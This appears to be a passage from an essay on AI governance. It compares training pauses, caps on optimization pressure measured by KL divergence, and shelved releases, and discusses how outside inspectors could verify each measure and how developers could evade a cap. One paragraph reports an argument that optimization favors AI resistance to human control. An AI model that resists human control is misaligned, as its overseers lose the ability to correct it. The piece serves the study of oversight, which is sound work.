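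OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own initiative (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

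On September 29, six companies, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### Slowing down without capping pressure

A pause delays training, but once training resumes, the developer can optimize against the same proxy as strongly as before. A cap instead limits how far selection moves a system from its base, and a developer could respect it while building larger models as fast as possible. Shelving a release limits who can use a model that the developer has already trained.

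Delay can still reduce the harm from a flawed proxy, as Worley's worry about the speed of progress implies. During a pause, developers could look for exploits, improve their checks or measure how often the base causes harm, which would make it easier to choose a sensible cap. If they resume with the same proxy and training method, the delay will have provided very little protection against Goodhart's law.

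Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on optimization because they think optimizing general-purpose systems for performance favors resistance to human control, which rules out some high-scoring behavior. If they are right, slower training would only postpone the problem, unless it also stopped before resistance emerged or gave developers time to remove the incentive to resist. They also observe that leading laboratories pursue more autonomous systems for their economic, scientific and military potential, so the developers bound by a limit would have strong reasons to oppose it.

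### What an outsider could verify

A shelved release is the easiest of these measures to verify, since anyone can see whether a product is on sale. A training pause is harder to verify because, although outsiders can estimate the many chips and large amount of electricity that a large training run needs, a company can use the same data center to answer customers' requests. An inspector would probably need the company's own records to tell the two uses apart.

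A cap on optimization pressure is even harder, although the basic measurement is simple. An inspector with both the base model and the trained model could estimate the KL divergence between them from sampled answers, without knowing the true objective.

But a developer could pass this test and still apply a great deal of pressure:

- The developer could optimize a model heavily and then present the result as the base. To prevent this, the inspector would need the earlier checkpoints, back to a base that everyone had agreed on.
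- It could run best-of-1,000 selection on the trained model's outputs. This leaves the network unchanged, so the inspector would have to see how the company actually runs the system.
- It could leave a rare exploit in place, which an inspector might need millions of sampled decisions to rule out.

An inspector would also find some limits easier to check than others. Maier and colleagues suggest restricting a model's size or stopping its training early. The inspector could verify the size from the finished network. To check that a developer stopped training early enough, the inspector would have to know where more optimization becomes harmful, which Maier and colleagues say nobody can know in advance. The size limit is easier to enforce, but it restricts everything the model can do, including tasks where the proxy is reliable.

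The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could make a cap on optimization pressure more practical if the companies let them see the base models, the training checkpoints and how each system selects its outputs. Without that access, rivals could not tell whether a developer had kept its cap or secretly loosened it, so each of the ten firms in the example would have a strong reason to loosen its own.
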